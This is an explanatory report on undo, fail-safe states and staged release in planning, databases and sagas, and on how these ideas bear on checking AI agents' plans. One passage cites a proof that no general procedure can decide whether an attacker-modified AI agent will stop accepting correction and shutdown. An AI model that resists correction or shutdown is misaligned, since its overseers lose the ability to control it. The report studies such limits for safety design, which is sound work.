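# Rollback, fail-safe states and staged release in engineering, and what they offer for constraining AI plans

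## What does it mean to be able to undo an action?

Rollback, fail-safe design and staged release are engineering methods for limiting the damage a mistake does. Engineers use them alongside testing and review, which are meant to catch mistakes beforehand, because no amount of checking finds every fault. Rollback is most familiar from databases, fail-safe design from lifts, trains and industrial machines, and staged release from software updates. Researchers have recently begun to apply the same ideas to AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools or machines to carry out tasks such as editing files, sending messages, booking tickets and changing access rights.

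A writer who deletes a paragraph by accident can press "undo" to get it back. When the flame goes out in a gas heater with a flame sensor, a valve closes and stays closed. This doesn't reverse what has already happened, but it leaves the heater in a condition that harms nobody, which engineers call a safe state. If a cook tries a new recipe on two friends before serving it at a wedding, a bad dish makes two people ill instead of two hundred, though the trial doesn't undo or stop anything. These methods can't replace one another. The two friends are still ill, and closing the valve doesn't help someone who has already breathed the gas.

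Undoing sounds like the simplest of these methods. The difficulty lies in saying what exactly has to come back.

### The definition in planning research

Automated planning is the branch of AI research that looks for sequences of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Its classic formalism, STRIPS, describes a state as a set of facts that hold at one moment. An action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, as well as facts it adds and facts it deletes. Taking action *a* in state *s* produces the state

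*s′* = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

that is, the old facts minus the deleted ones plus the added ones. Loading a package onto a truck deletes "the package is in the warehouse" and adds "the package is on the truck".

*On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) defines reversibility broadly enough to cover earlier definitions. An action *a* is reversible for a set *S* of states if, for every state *s* in *S* where the action is possible, some sequence π of available actions leads from the result back to *s*. In symbols, π[*a*[*s*]] = *s*. For example, unloading a package from a truck reverses loading it. Whether an action is reversible depends on the states in *S* and the available actions. If the truck is locked and the key is lost, loading becomes irreversible even though loading itself has not changed.

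The sequence π may differ from one state to the next. Anyone with paint can reverse "paint the door blue" by repainting the door in its old colour, but that colour may be red in one house and green in another. The definition requires only that a suitable sequence exists, not that anyone knows it. Uniform reversibility is stricter, since the same sequence must work from every state in *S*. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026) extends both notions from single actions to whole families, such as loading any package onto any truck. It shows that one fixed sequence works from every possible state only if the action's preconditions already contain every fact that the action or its reversal touches. Roughly, the action's description must include whatever the action will overwrite. Most real actions don't meet this condition, so practical undo systems save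 some of the old state first.

It can also be hard to determine whether an action can be undone. Morak and colleagues show that any planning task can be turned into a question about reversibility by adding a special opening action and closing action, so that the opening action is reversible exactly when the task has a plan. If the set of objects is fixed and finite, an algorithm can always answer the question, though the memory needed may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In its most general form, the question is undecidable, which means no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

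### What the answer depends on

Whether an action can be undone depends on what we count as part of the state. Suppose someone posts a message in a group chat and Anna reads it. If the state includes only the contents of the chat, deleting the message undoes the post. If it also includes the fact that Anna has read the message, no available action restores the earlier state. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a study of the actions AI agents take through software tools, therefore defines in advance what counts as state. For a database, it counts the tables and rows but not how the file is laid out on disk.

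Whether an action can be undone also depends on who must undo it and when. An employee who deletes a shared folder may have no access to the backup, in which case only an administrator can restore the folder. Many services keep deleted files for a limited period, so a deletion that is reversible at first may be permanent a month later.

The planning definition sets no limit on the length of the return sequence, so an action still counts as reversible if undoing it takes more effort than the file is worth. Some resources can't be recovered at all. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026), which studies agents whose users change their instructions halfway through a task, treats the time and computation already spent as sunk. It also distinguishes the agent's own working record, which can always be cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which can be rolled back only in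 part. For example, cutting the last ten entries from the record doesn't remove the email from the recipient's inbox.

### Three requirements for exact restoration

Restoration means returning a system to the state it was in before an action. Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for doing this exactly:

- Someone or something recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
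- The actor already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's intervention.
- No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log, which lists who did what and when, may provide the record needed to undo an action. But the actor may still lack the authority to undo it, or the log may come too late to keep outsiders from seeing the change.

A deleted private file can be restored exactly by copying it back from a current backup in a folder its owner controls. If the owner worked on the file for an hour after the last backup, that hour's work is missing from the backup and is lost. If only the IT department can open the backup, the file may well be recovered, but the person who deleted it can't restore it alone. Waghmare and Sufi classify a case that needs another person's help as "hard to recover", one step short of irreversible.

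Undoing a change is harder in a shared file. An agent changes one paragraph at ten o'clock, a colleague rewrites another at eleven, and at noon someone notices that the agent's change was wrong. Restoring the copy from before ten returns the file to its earlier state but destroys the colleague's work. In the planning definition, nothing happens between an action and its reversal, so the state before the action is the same as the state we would be in had the action never happened. Once other people act in the meantime, the two states differ, and the person asking for an undo almost always wants the second, which keeps the colleague's work. Waghmare and Sufi found in controlled tests that a restored file can match the original perfectly while later work disappears, so they treat the survival of later legitimate changes as a separate check. Software can sometimes undo the agent's change and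 keep the colleague's, but if both changed the same line, a person may have to choose.

Copies can't undo a message that its readers remember. Even if the record is perfect and the author has every right to delete the message, the readers still know what it contained. Jim Gray, a database researcher, called actions that nobody can undo "real actions". His standard example was a machine dispensing cash.

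How strictly to apply the requirement about outsiders is a matter of judgement. Waghmare and Sufi class deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible, but they judge a file edit that happens to trigger a notification by whether the file can be recovered. They acknowledge that a reviewer who counted every possible notification or observer might rate the same edit as less reversible. That stricter standard is reasonable, but few actions on a shared system could be undone exactly enough to meet it.

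### Compensation and severity

Where restoration is impossible, a later action may compensate for the earlier one, making up for it without erasing it. Zhai and colleagues give the examples of sending a correction after a mistaken email and paying a fee to cancel a booked ticket. They define a reversible action as one with an exact inverse, so that doing the action and then its inverse is equivalent to doing nothing. A compensable action has no such inverse, but some later action brings the world to a state acceptable under the user's new instructions.

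Whether a follow-up is "acceptable" depends largely on whose position it has to repair. Zhai and colleagues treat the mistaken email as compensable because a correction can satisfy the user who changed the request. Waghmare and Sufi treat an email to an outsider as irreversible because the recipient has read it. A correction may be enough for a wrong meeting time, but it repairs almost nothing when a medical record is leaked, and the person harmed is not the user who gave the instructions. Waghmare and Sufi call for spelling out the cost of compensation and what may acceptably be left unrepaired, since being able to issue a refund does not show that the refund settles everything.

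Compensation also comes in degrees. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a system that scores an agent's proposed action between 0 and 1 before the agent takes it. An action with an exact inverse scores *w*, a human curator's confidence in that inverse. An action that can only be compensated for scores *w* × (1 − loss), where the curator also sets the loss, for example to reflect a cancellation fee. An irreversible action scores zero. A sequence receives the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one irreversible step gives the whole sequence a score of zero, which seems right. The rule is less convincing for partial losses. If *w* is 1, ten cancellations with a loss of 0.1 each score 0.9 together, the same as a single cancellation, even though the fees add up.

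Reversibility does not measure how bad an action is. Someone can cut the power to a hospital ward with a switch and restore it with the same switch, but a patient on a ventilator may die in between. Reading a birthday greeting cannot be undone, but it is harmless. Including the patient in the description of the state would make a fatal power cut irreversible, but it would not account for temporary harm, such as an hour of pain, after which every recorded fact may be the same as before. Waghmare and Sufi decline to use reversibility as a substitute for judging severity, and Kang and colleagues present their score as a measure of recoverability, not overall safety.

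### What a plan leaves behind

An AI plan is a sequence of actions that an AI agent proposes or carries out to reach a goal. In the planning formalism, a sequence π is a plan for a set of goal facts *G* from a starting state *s*₀ if *G* ⊆ π[*s*₀], meaning that every goal fact holds after the last action. The definition doesn't constrain any other facts. If the goal is "the inbox is empty", a plan that archives the mail and a plan that deletes it both succeed. A plan also doesn't have to be a fixed list of steps. In the online discussion of *A list of core AI safety problems*, one proposal is for a very capable AI to provide its plan as a small controller, with an argument that the controller meets a formal specification in a model of the world.

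*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) develops this approach in general terms. A world model describes what the AI's outputs would cause, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the specification is met, or a bound on the probability of failure. Such a guarantee often covers only a limited time. A plan's verified horizon is the length of time over which it has been shown to be safe.

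One reason for the limit is mathematical. Nayebi (2025) proves in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI agent, once an attacker has modified it, will ever stop accepting correction and shutdown. The question can be checked over a finite horizon, but the check gives no information about what happens afterwards. Pérez-Acle (2026) illustrates this in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* with a program that works through the square numbers and performs a forbidden operation when it finds one that is not below a million. The violation comes at step 1,001, so the program would pass a test of 1,000 steps.

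The other reason is that errors in the world model accumulate. In a simple case given by Dalrymple and colleagues, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so a plan proved safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. *AI Harness* (2026) makes the related point that a constant, non-zero chance of error per step gives no guarantee over unlimited time.

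A plan can therefore be safe for as far ahead as anyone has checked and still lead to a position where failure can't be avoided. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021), a paper on machines that learn by trial and error, defines a course of events as safe to horizon *H* if every state within that horizon is safe. It defines a violation as inevitable in a state if every course of events from there leads to one. A course that is safe to horizon *H* can end in such a state. For example, a car heading for a wall may be safe for the next second but by then be too close to stop in time.

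An end-state condition closes the gap by requiring a plan to leave the world in an acceptable state when its verified horizon ends. The need for one came up in the online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. One participant proposed giving an AI goals that expire, so that it would have less reason to lock the world into a single path. Another asked whether this would also remove any guarantee about outcomes after the expiry date. It would, unless the plan also had to meet an end-state condition.

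Such a condition must cover both the state when the agent finishes its task and any effects still pending, such as a payment it ordered that has yet to settle. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) requires that the goal and the safety limits still hold after every effect that the outside service has already accepted. In a real service, nobody may have a complete list of those effects, and seeing nothing happen for a while does not prove that no more are coming.

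## How does a database undo unfinished work?

A database can meet all three requirements for exact restoration while work is still in progress, because every user reaches the data through it. It records each old value, can write that value back without asking anyone, and can hide a change until the work is complete.

### A transfer with a crash in the middle

Suppose account A holds 500, account B holds 200, and a customer transfers 100 from A to B. The program replaces A's balance with 400 and then B's with 300. If the power fails between the two steps, A holds 400, B still holds 200, and 100 is missing from the bank's records, even though the program contains no error.

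To prevent this, a database treats the debit and the credit as one transaction, a group of operations that takes effect completely or not at all. The program ends the transaction with a commit, which makes the work permanent, or an abort, which removes it. *The Problem*, the opening chapter of Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman's database textbook (1987), describes a transfer interrupted by a crash after the debit. The crash usually wipes out the program's working memory, including the amount it was about to credit, so the transfer can't resume where it stopped and the database has to abort it.

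To do so it needs a log, a file to which it adds a record of every change. Gray, McJones and colleagues (1981), in *The Recovery Manager of the System R Database Manager*, describe the log of System R, an experimental IBM database. Each record of a change identifies the transaction and the item, and gives the item's old and new values. Simplified, the log of a completed transfer looks like this:

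| Record | Transaction | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T1 | begin |
| 2 | T1 | account A: old value 500, new value 400 |
| 3 | T1 | account B: old value 200, new value 300 |
| 4 | T1 | commit |

The database undoes the transfer by reading these records backwards and putting back the old values, and redoes it by reading them forwards and writing the new ones. If the database crashes between the debit and the credit, the log ends at record 2, so the database writes 500 back into account A.

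### Why the log has to reach the disk first

Main memory is faster than disk but, unlike disk, loses its contents when the power fails. Databases therefore change data in memory and often copy it to disk later, so a crash can leave the disk wrong in two ways. The disk may hold A's new balance of 400 although the transfer never finished, in which case the database undoes the change and restores 500. Or it may still hold 500 although the transfer committed and the customer has a receipt, in which case the database redoes the change.

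Both repairs depend on the order of writes to disk. Under write-ahead logging, the database must write the log record containing the old value to disk before it overwrites that value. If it wrote the 400 first and the power failed before it wrote the log record, nothing on the disk would show that A had ever held 500. If it wrote the log record first and the power failed before the 400 reached the account, undoing the logged change would only write 500 over 500, which does no damage.

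For redo to work, a transaction may not commit until all its log records are on disk, with the commit record last. In System R, a transaction commits when its commit record appears on disk. Lindsay (2008), in *Jim Gray at IBM*, a short account by a colleague, points out that this step has to be a single write. Recovery therefore never leaves a transfer half done. If the crash comes just before that write, the database undoes the whole transfer, even if both new balances have already reached the disk. If it comes just after, the database redoes whatever is missing.

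### What happens at restart

Reading the whole log after every crash would take too long, so databases make regular checkpoints. At a checkpoint, System R saved its data to disk and listed the transactions still in progress. After a crash, it returned to the data saved at the last checkpoint and read the log from there. It then undid the changes that transactions without a commit record ("losers") had made before the checkpoint, and redid the changes that transactions with one ("winners") had made after it.

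*ARIES* (Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, 1992) changed the order. Its method first redoes every missing change, including those made by unfinished transactions, until the database is back in its state at the moment of the crash. It then rolls back the unfinished transactions. It also logs each step of the rollback and never undoes such a step, so if the power fails again during recovery, the log shows how far the last attempt got.

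A database can crash again while it is recovering from a crash. *Centralized Recovery*, a later chapter of the 1987 textbook, therefore requires that a restart that is interrupted and run again produce the same result as an uninterrupted one. Setting A's balance to 500 can be repeated safely, but some logs record changes in a form such as "add 100", which gives the wrong balance if applied twice. ARIES therefore stores, with each page of data, the number of the last log record applied to it, so that a restart can skip changes the page already contains.

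Databases routinely undo transactions. Gray and colleagues reported that about 97% of transactions succeeded, and that almost all the others failed because a user had entered something wrong or cancelled. At one transaction per second, the database had to undo one about twice a minute. The system crashed every few days, and restarting took 15 seconds on average with a checkpoint every five minutes. Once or twice a year a disk lost its data, and the operators had to load an older copy and redo everything the log had recorded since. Keeping the log typically added less than 5% to the instructions a transaction executed.

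### Atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability

Haerder and Reuter (1983), in *Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery*, gave the properties of a transaction the name by which programmers still know them, ACID:

- Atomicity: either all of the transaction's changes take effect or none do.
- Consistency: a transaction that commits leaves the database in a state its rules allow. In a bank, for instance, a transfer must not alter the total of all balances.
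- Isolation: other transactions running at the same time can't see its intermediate steps.
- Durability: once it has committed, its results survive any later failure.

Consistency depends largely on whoever writes the program. A program that debits 100 and credits 1,000 breaks the bank's rules, but the database will commit the result unless someone has built in a check. *Centralized Recovery* treats faulty programs and data-entry errors as problems that recovery can't repair automatically. If a clerk types 1,000 instead of 100, the log protects the wrong transfer from crashes just as it would the right one. The clerk can still abort the transfer if someone notices the mistake before the commit.

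### Why undo depends on isolation

Suppose the transfer T1 has raised B's balance from 200 to 300 but has not yet committed. Another transaction, T2, reads the 300 and pays 250 from B to a third account, C. Then T1 aborts. B only had 200, so T2 should not have made the payment, and the database must undo T2 as well. If a third transaction has spent the money paid into C, the database must undo that transaction too. Database researchers call this a cascading abort. Bernstein and colleagues warn that one failure could force uncontrollably many transactions to abort.

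The problem is worse if T2 has already committed. Keeping T2 means accepting a payment based on a balance that never existed, while undoing it breaks the guarantee that committed work is permanent. A transaction must therefore at least wait to commit until every transaction whose values it read has committed. This rule preserves the guarantee but still allows cascades. To prevent them, a database lets transactions read only committed values.

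Overwriting causes a separate problem, even when no transaction reads anything. Suppose a customer's credit limit is 1,000. T1 sets it to 2,000, T2 sets it to 3,000 without reading the old value, and T1 aborts. Restoring the value from before T1's change would put back 1,000 and wipe out T2's work, just as restoring the shared file destroyed a colleague's work. If T2 then aborts as well, the same method would restore 2,000, a value set by the aborted T1. The limit should be 3,000 after the first abort and 1,000 after the second.

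Databases usually avoid this problem with locks. A transaction locks each record it changes and keeps the lock until it commits or finishes undoing its changes, so nobody else can build on the change or overwrite it. Gray and colleagues call this essential if undo is to work "without erasing subsequent updates by other transactions". In the shared file, the colleague would have had to wait until the agent's edit was final.

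Two transactions can each wait for a lock that the other holds, and the database must then abort one of them. Strict isolation can also cause intolerable delays, according to Lindsay, and Gray himself devised weaker versions. One of them, "dirty read", lets a transaction read uncommitted changes. The database can still undo those changes exactly, but not the conclusions a reader has already drawn from them.

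A user can bypass even strict isolation. Bernstein and colleagues describe a user who reads the output of a transaction that hasn't committed and types something based on it into another. If the first transaction aborts, the second should abort too, but the database has no record that the second depends on the first. The remedy is to hold back all output until commit. That works well unless the transaction needs an answer from the user halfway through, since the user can't answer a question about output they haven't seen.

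### Real actions wait until commit

Output to a screen is one case of a more general difficulty. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, divided the actions in a transaction into three kinds:

| Kind of action | Gray's examples | If the transaction aborts |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | work on temporary files | there is no need to undo it |
| Protected | changes to database records | the database must undo it |
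| Real | operating a cash dispenser or an aircraft's wings | nobody can undo it |

Under Gray's rule, real actions wait until commit. In a withdrawal of 100, the program changes the balance and logs an instruction to dispense 100, but dispenses no cash yet. If the transaction aborts, the database restores the balance and drops the instruction. If it commits, the recovery system carries out the waiting instructions.

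If the system crashes between the commit and the payment, it has to go through the instructions again when it restarts. Gray numbers them so that the system can discard duplicates. For a cash machine, this presumably works only if the machine itself keeps count of the payments it has made. Otherwise there is no way to tell after a restart whether the notes came out just before the power failed. The dispenser may also jam after the commit, and then the bank has to correct the customer's account.

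System R did not enforce this rule. Its designers had not connected messages to the recovery system, so programs sent them directly to the user's terminal. In their sample program for a funds transfer, the message "TRANSFER DONE" goes out one step before the commit. A crash between the two steps would leave the customer with a confirmation of a transfer that the database then undid. Gray and colleagues called the omission "a major design error".

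Gray illustrated the limits of undo with a Greek myth. Theseus unrolled a ball of thread as he walked into the Labyrinth, killed the Minotaur, and followed the thread back to the entrance. The thread was a log he could use to reverse his route but not to revive the Minotaur, which, in Gray's words, "was not a protected object".

A transaction can delay a real-world action until commit only if none of its other steps depend on the result. Dispensing cash can wait because it comes last. In *A Conversation with Jim Gray*, an interview in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, Gray gave drilling a hole in metal as another action that is hard to undo. A machine that must drill the hole and measure it before choosing a bolt can't leave the drilling until the end.

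### What the method assumes

All of this relies on the database controlling every route by which one transaction can affect another. Bernstein and colleagues allow transactions to exchange messages only if the messages are stored in the database, where the same rules apply.

Several databases can commit a transaction together through a procedure called two-phase commit. A coordinator checks whether each database is ready, and the transaction goes ahead only if all of them are. Gray compares this to a wedding, in which the minister asks both parties before pronouncing them married. Once a database has reported that it is ready, it can't back out on its own and must wait for the coordinator's decision. While the System R team was testing this feature, some transactions stayed in doubt for two weeks. Every participant must also keep its work reversible until the decision arrives, which a cash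 machine can't do once it has paid out.

The method also assumes that every protected action can be undone and that the log needed to undo it survives. For each type of action, the System R programmers had to write one routine to do it, another to undo it and a third to redo it. They judged this 30% harder than writing an action without recovery, and it took about 20% more code. To protect the log, System R could keep two copies on separate disks. Over about 25 years of combined service at various sites, almost all unrecoverable losses came from operators' mistakes, such as failing to make backup copies, or from bugs in the program that copied the disks.

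Finally, the work has to be short. Gray wrote that the largest airlines and banks had about 10,000 terminals but only about 100 transactions active at once, each lasting a second or two. He contrasted this with a travel agent who books flights, a car and a hotel over several days. If each such booking were a single transaction, it would keep its records locked the whole time, and thousands of bookings would be open at once. Gray estimated that deadlocks, in which transactions wait for each other's locks, increase with the square of the number of simultaneous transactions and the fourth power of their size. A hundred times as many transactions would mean 10,000 times as many deadlocks. A crash would also erase days of work instead of seconds, though saving intermediate points could limit that loss.

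Gray proposed giving up some isolation. A booking that is waiting for a customer's reply would hold no locks, so other transactions could see and change the same records before it committed. Undoing the booking would then have to preserve their changes, which is possible if the log records differences instead of old values. Suppose transaction T1 adds 100 to a balance of 500, T2 withdraws 50, and T1 aborts. Subtracting 100 gives 450, which is correct, whereas restoring the old value of 500 would erase the withdrawal. But if T2 had withdrawn 580 from the 600 it saw, subtracting 100 would leave the account overdrawn by 80. Gray knew of a commercial system that used this method for addition and subtraction, and wrote that nobody knew how far it would generalise.

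Haerder and Reuter similarly did not think it feasible to treat a step in computer-aided design as all-or-nothing, since a single step can take days or weeks. For the travel agent, Gray proposed committing each booking separately and recording how to cancel it, an early form of what was later called a "saga".

### What commit means

A database can abort a transaction for any reason until it commits, so a user who relies on the transaction's results before then does so at their own risk. After the commit, the database can no longer abort it. Gray lists the commit among the real actions, alongside dispensing cash, because other people may act on the result from then on and the database no longer keeps track of who they are. The old values may remain in the log for some time, but writing them back could overwrite changes others have made since.

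After that, only a new transaction can correct the old one. Gray traces the principle to accountants, who never alter an entry in the books but mark the error and add another entry to correct it. If an employer underpays someone, it makes a second payment for the difference, and the first stays on record.

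## What can be done once others have seen the result?

A database can hold back its output until commit because its transactions are short and have a clear end. A text editor or a telephone exchange runs for days, shows results throughout, and has no single moment of completion. When it crashes, people and other machines have already seen some of its results, and what it does after restarting has to agree with what they saw.

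### The output commit rule

Long-running programs, like databases, usually save their whole state at checkpoints and restart from the latest copy after a crash.

Rollback becomes harder when programs exchange messages. Suppose a warehouse program tells a billing program that it has shipped an order, then crashes and restarts from a checkpoint it took before sending the message. The billing program now holds a message that the warehouse program has no record of sending. To make the two agree, the billing program must roll back too, which may force a third program to do the same. If each program takes its checkpoints independently, one crash can send all of them back to the beginning. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes this "domino effect" and ways to prevent it.

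The billing program can at least roll back, which a printer or a cash machine can't. Elnozahy and colleagues call everything that cannot roll back "the outside world". Before a system sends output there, they say, it must make sure that it can recover the state from which it sent the output, whatever fails later. This is known as the output commit problem. Gray's rule that real actions wait until commit serves the same purpose for a transaction. A program with no natural end has to secure its state again before each output.

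Input needs similar care because a user may not type the same thing twice, so programs commonly save each input to disk before processing it.

Saving a full checkpoint before every output would be slow, so many systems keep a log as well. The log records every event that might turn out differently a second time, such as the arrival of a message. A restarted program can then replay these events in their original order and reach the same state as before. This works only if the system can identify every such event. How long output has to wait depends on the method:

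| Method | What must happen before output leaves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated checkpoints | The programs save a matching set of checkpoints | Each output waits a long time |
| Pessimistic logging | The program pauses until its logged events are on disk | Normal running is slower |
| Optimistic logging | The program runs on, but output waits until all the log records it depends on are on disk | Recovery and output are more complicated |
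| Causal logging | The program saves a record of the events it depends on, including those in other programs | Recovery can be complex |

### When saving the work also saves the fault

The output commit rule prevents a system from contradicting output that others have already seen. It also requires the system to keep the state that produced the output, even if that state is faulty. In 2000, three computer scientists at Compaq and the University of Michigan worked out when this requirement makes recovery impossible, and tried to measure how often that happens.

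They judged recovery by what the user sees. Recovery is correct if, ignoring repeated items, the output from before and after the crash could have come from a single run without a crash. For example, a program that flips a coin once and shows the result might show "heads", crash, restart from before the flip, flip again and show "tails". A run without a crash would show only one of these, so the program should have saved the result before showing it.

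Their Save-work rule generalises this. Before a program produces output, every chance event that could have influenced that output must be committed, including events in other programs. Committing means saving the state permanently, so that a restart never goes back beyond it. Chance events must also be committed before any other commit that depends on them, or one program could permanently save a result that another has lost. The researchers proved that the rule guarantees correct recovery when a failure simply stops the program, as a power cut does.

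Bugs are harder to deal with, because a program may keep running after something has gone wrong. Suppose a bug erases the address of some data, and the program crashes a minute later when it tries to use that address. If the program commits during that minute, the damage becomes part of the saved state and every restart ends in the same crash. Committing just before the bug occurs doesn't help either if nothing after the commit can turn out differently, because the restarted program will run into the bug again.

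The researchers call a stretch of execution a "dangerous path" if a commit on it could make the crash unavoidable. They find these paths by working backwards from the crash. A step is on a dangerous path if every possible continuation leads to a crash. It is also on one if only some continuations lead to a crash, but which one occurs depends on something that will probably be the same after a restart, such as what the user types or how full the disk is. The timing of a message, however, may well differ after a restart and let the program avoid the bug. The Lose-work rule forbids committing on a dangerous path. General-purpose recovery that needs no help from the application's programmers is guaranteed to be possible only if the program follows this rule.

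The two rules conflict whenever a program produces output on a dangerous path that began with a chance event:

1. Between the last chance event and the output, each step follows automatically from the one before. If the output is on a dangerous path, this whole stretch is too.
2. Save-work requires a commit somewhere in this stretch, after the chance event and before the output.
3. Lose-work forbids a commit anywhere in it.

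To see how often this happens, the researchers planted bugs in the text editor nvi and the database postgres. They changed the source code in seven ways, for example by deleting an instruction, leaving a variable without an initial value or corrupting data in memory. They collected about 50 crashes for each type of bug. A recovery system committed the program's state just before each visible output, and the researchers recorded whether any commit came between the bug taking effect and the crash. They then restarted the programs with the bug switched off. The programs recovered if and only if no such commit had occurred.

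A commit had preserved the damage in 37% of nvi's crashes and 33% of postgres's. The rate varied widely by type of bug. When the bug corrupted the heap, an area of memory where programs keep much of their data, the rate was 83% in nvi and 92% in postgres. It was zero in nvi for bugs that corrupted the stack, another area of memory.

The researchers' overall estimate was much worse, with the two rules conflicting in more than 90% of application faults. Earlier research on three other widely used programs had found that only 5–15% of bugs depended on chance events. The rest recurred every time the program reached the same point, so their dangerous paths went back to the program's starting state, which always counts as committed. Even if 15% of bugs depend on chance and 65% of those leave the saved state undamaged, recovery is possible in only 0.15 × 0.65, or about 10%, of crashes.

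The researchers reached that figure by applying the mix of bugs in three programs to two others, a step they called "somewhat questionable". Most of the figure comes from bugs that would recur even if the program had never shown any output. The harm from committing for the sake of output is closer to the measured figure of about a third of crashes.

Faults in the operating system did less harm. The researchers planted bugs in the running system until they had caused 350 crashes for each program. Recovery failed in 15% of cases for nvi and 3% for postgres, mainly because many of these faults stopped the machine before they could damage the program's own data. Following Save-work added at most 12% to running time in the best configuration for each program tested, if the computer had memory whose contents survived a crash. With an ordinary disk, the text editor took 12% longer, a chip-design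 program took 27% longer, and a simulation spread over four computers took about three and a half times as long.

All of this assumes that a program detects a fault and stops before it produces wrong output. In the tests with planted application bugs, 7–9% of runs gave wrong results without crashing. The researchers recommend checking data for damage before each commit, which would catch some of these errors. If a wrong result still reaches someone, restarting the program doesn't correct it.

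### Sagas

Compensation is the usual answer to a wrong or unwanted result that others have already seen. Gray suggested committing each of a travel agent's bookings separately and recording how to cancel it. Garcia-Molina and Salem turned this idea into a general method in *SAGAS* (1987).

A saga is a long piece of work split into ordinary transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, each of which commits by itself. For each transaction Tᵢ that may need reversing, the programmer also writes a compensating transaction Cᵢ. The system guarantees that it will run either

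T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or, if the work stops after the first *j* transactions,

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

Suppose a customer books a trip. T₁ reserves a seat on a flight, T₂ reserves a hotel room and T₃ charges the customer's card. If the bank declines the card, T₃ hasn't committed, so the database can abort it. But the reservations have committed, so the system runs C₂ to cancel the room and then C₁ to cancel the seat. Working backwards makes sense because later steps often depend on earlier ones, as the hotel dates depend on the flight. T₃ needs no compensating transaction because the saga is complete once T₃ commits.

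C₁ has to subtract one from the current number of reservations, as in Gray's method for reversing additions to a balance. Writing back the old number would erase any bookings made since T₁. A compensation is therefore a program, and the system must store its code as safely as its data. A conventional database, by contrast, can undo an unfinished transaction from the log even if the application's code has been lost.

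A saga does not provide isolation, so other customers see the seat as taken as soon as T₁ commits. If it was the last one, someone who asks a minute later finds the flight full and may book with another airline. C₁ makes the seat available again, but it doesn't bring that customer back. And if the first customer finds another card an hour later, somebody else may have taken the seat. Garcia-Molina and Salem accept that others will act on a saga's intermediate results. When two parts of a saga run in parallel and T₂ has read data written by T₁, compensating for T₁ does not require compensating for T₂ first.

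Intermediate results must therefore make sense on their own. Garcia-Molina and Salem give the example of a program that withdraws money from one account and pays it into another later. If the program keeps the amount only in its own memory, an auditor who checks the books in between will find money missing. They propose recording the amount in the database as money in transit and making sure the audit program counts it.

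Sometimes a saga can go forward instead of compensating. If it crashes while calculating interest for thousands of accounts, it can resume at the account where it stopped. This works only if each step will eventually succeed when retried. arc42's *saga pattern*, a guide for software designers, combines the two approaches. The steps before a chosen "pivot" have compensations. Once the pivot commits, the saga must go forward, so every later step must be one that will eventually succeed if retried. In the trip booking, charging the card could be the pivot and sending the tickets a later step. With this order, a customer whose booking fails also doesn't see a charge followed by a refund.

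### When a compensation fails

A compensation can fail like any other program. The hotel's computer may be down when C₂ tries to cancel the room, in which case trying again later will probably work. If C₂ contains a bug, each attempt is likely to fail the same way, and the saga can neither finish nor go back. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest having a second version of the compensation, written differently, or asking a programmer to repair the first. They call manual repair inelegant but practical. A waiting saga holds no locks, so it barely slows down other users. But the customer's room remains booked in the meantime, and if the hotel's deadline for free cancellation passes during the repair, the delay costs money.

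Some compensations can't restore the earlier state even when they work as intended. The server manufacturer Oxide describes a saga for deleting a virtual disk, in which one step marks the disk as "Destroyed". If the saga has to roll back, the compensation marks the disk as "Faulted" instead of restoring its previous status, because other steps have already deleted data that the disk needs. The disk is unusable, but its status is now accurate, and a user or another program can start the deletion again. Leaving the system in a state where the work can be retried is a more modest aim than restoration, and designers can often achieve it.

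For actions outside the computer, Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest sending a second letter to explain a mistaken one, or asking the bank to stop a cheque. They doubt that anything could compensate for firing a missile.

### What counts as a correct compensation?

In *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, Colombo and Pace survey theories of compensation and find no accepted standard. They note that compensation, unlike rollback, leaves evidence of what happened. After a bank transfer and a refund, for example, the account's history still shows two transfers.

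A compensation therefore can't be required to restore every detail. Colombo and Pace write that the usual assumption is that the state after compensation is equivalent to the state before the action. The designer has to decide in what respects the two states should be equivalent. If a hotel keeps a cancellation fee, they are equivalent for the customer only if the comparison leaves out the customer's money.

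Theories also differ about the order of compensations. In some, compensations run in reverse order, and in others they run all at once. In a third group, the order depends on that of the original work, so steps done in parallel are also compensated for in parallel. Colombo and Pace illustrate why this matters with an online bookshop. The shop removes a book from its stock list, then packs the book and charges the customer at the same time, and then books a courier. If the charge fails, the correct response depends on whether the packing has finished. If it has, the shop must unpack the book before adding it back to the stock list, since the list would otherwise include a book that is still in a parcel.

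Once designers have chosen their compensations, they can check formally whether a saga behaves as intended. Colombo and Pace compare three methods, which differ in how much of a saga's history they take into account:

- **Completed actions.** The simplest method looks only at the set *S* of actions that succeeded. "No courier without payment" becomes: if *payment* ∉ *S*, then *courier* ∉ *S*.
- **Final states.** Each action receives a label such as "succeeded", "aborted", "compensated" or "half-compensated", and the designer lists the acceptable combinations. For the trip, "flight compensated, hotel compensated, payment aborted" would be acceptable, but "flight succeeded, hotel compensated, payment aborted" would not.
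- **Order of events.** The most detailed method records the sequence of events, so it can also check that payment came before the courier booking. It is more expensive, because there are many more possible sequences than sets.

None of these methods checks whether a refund was large enough.

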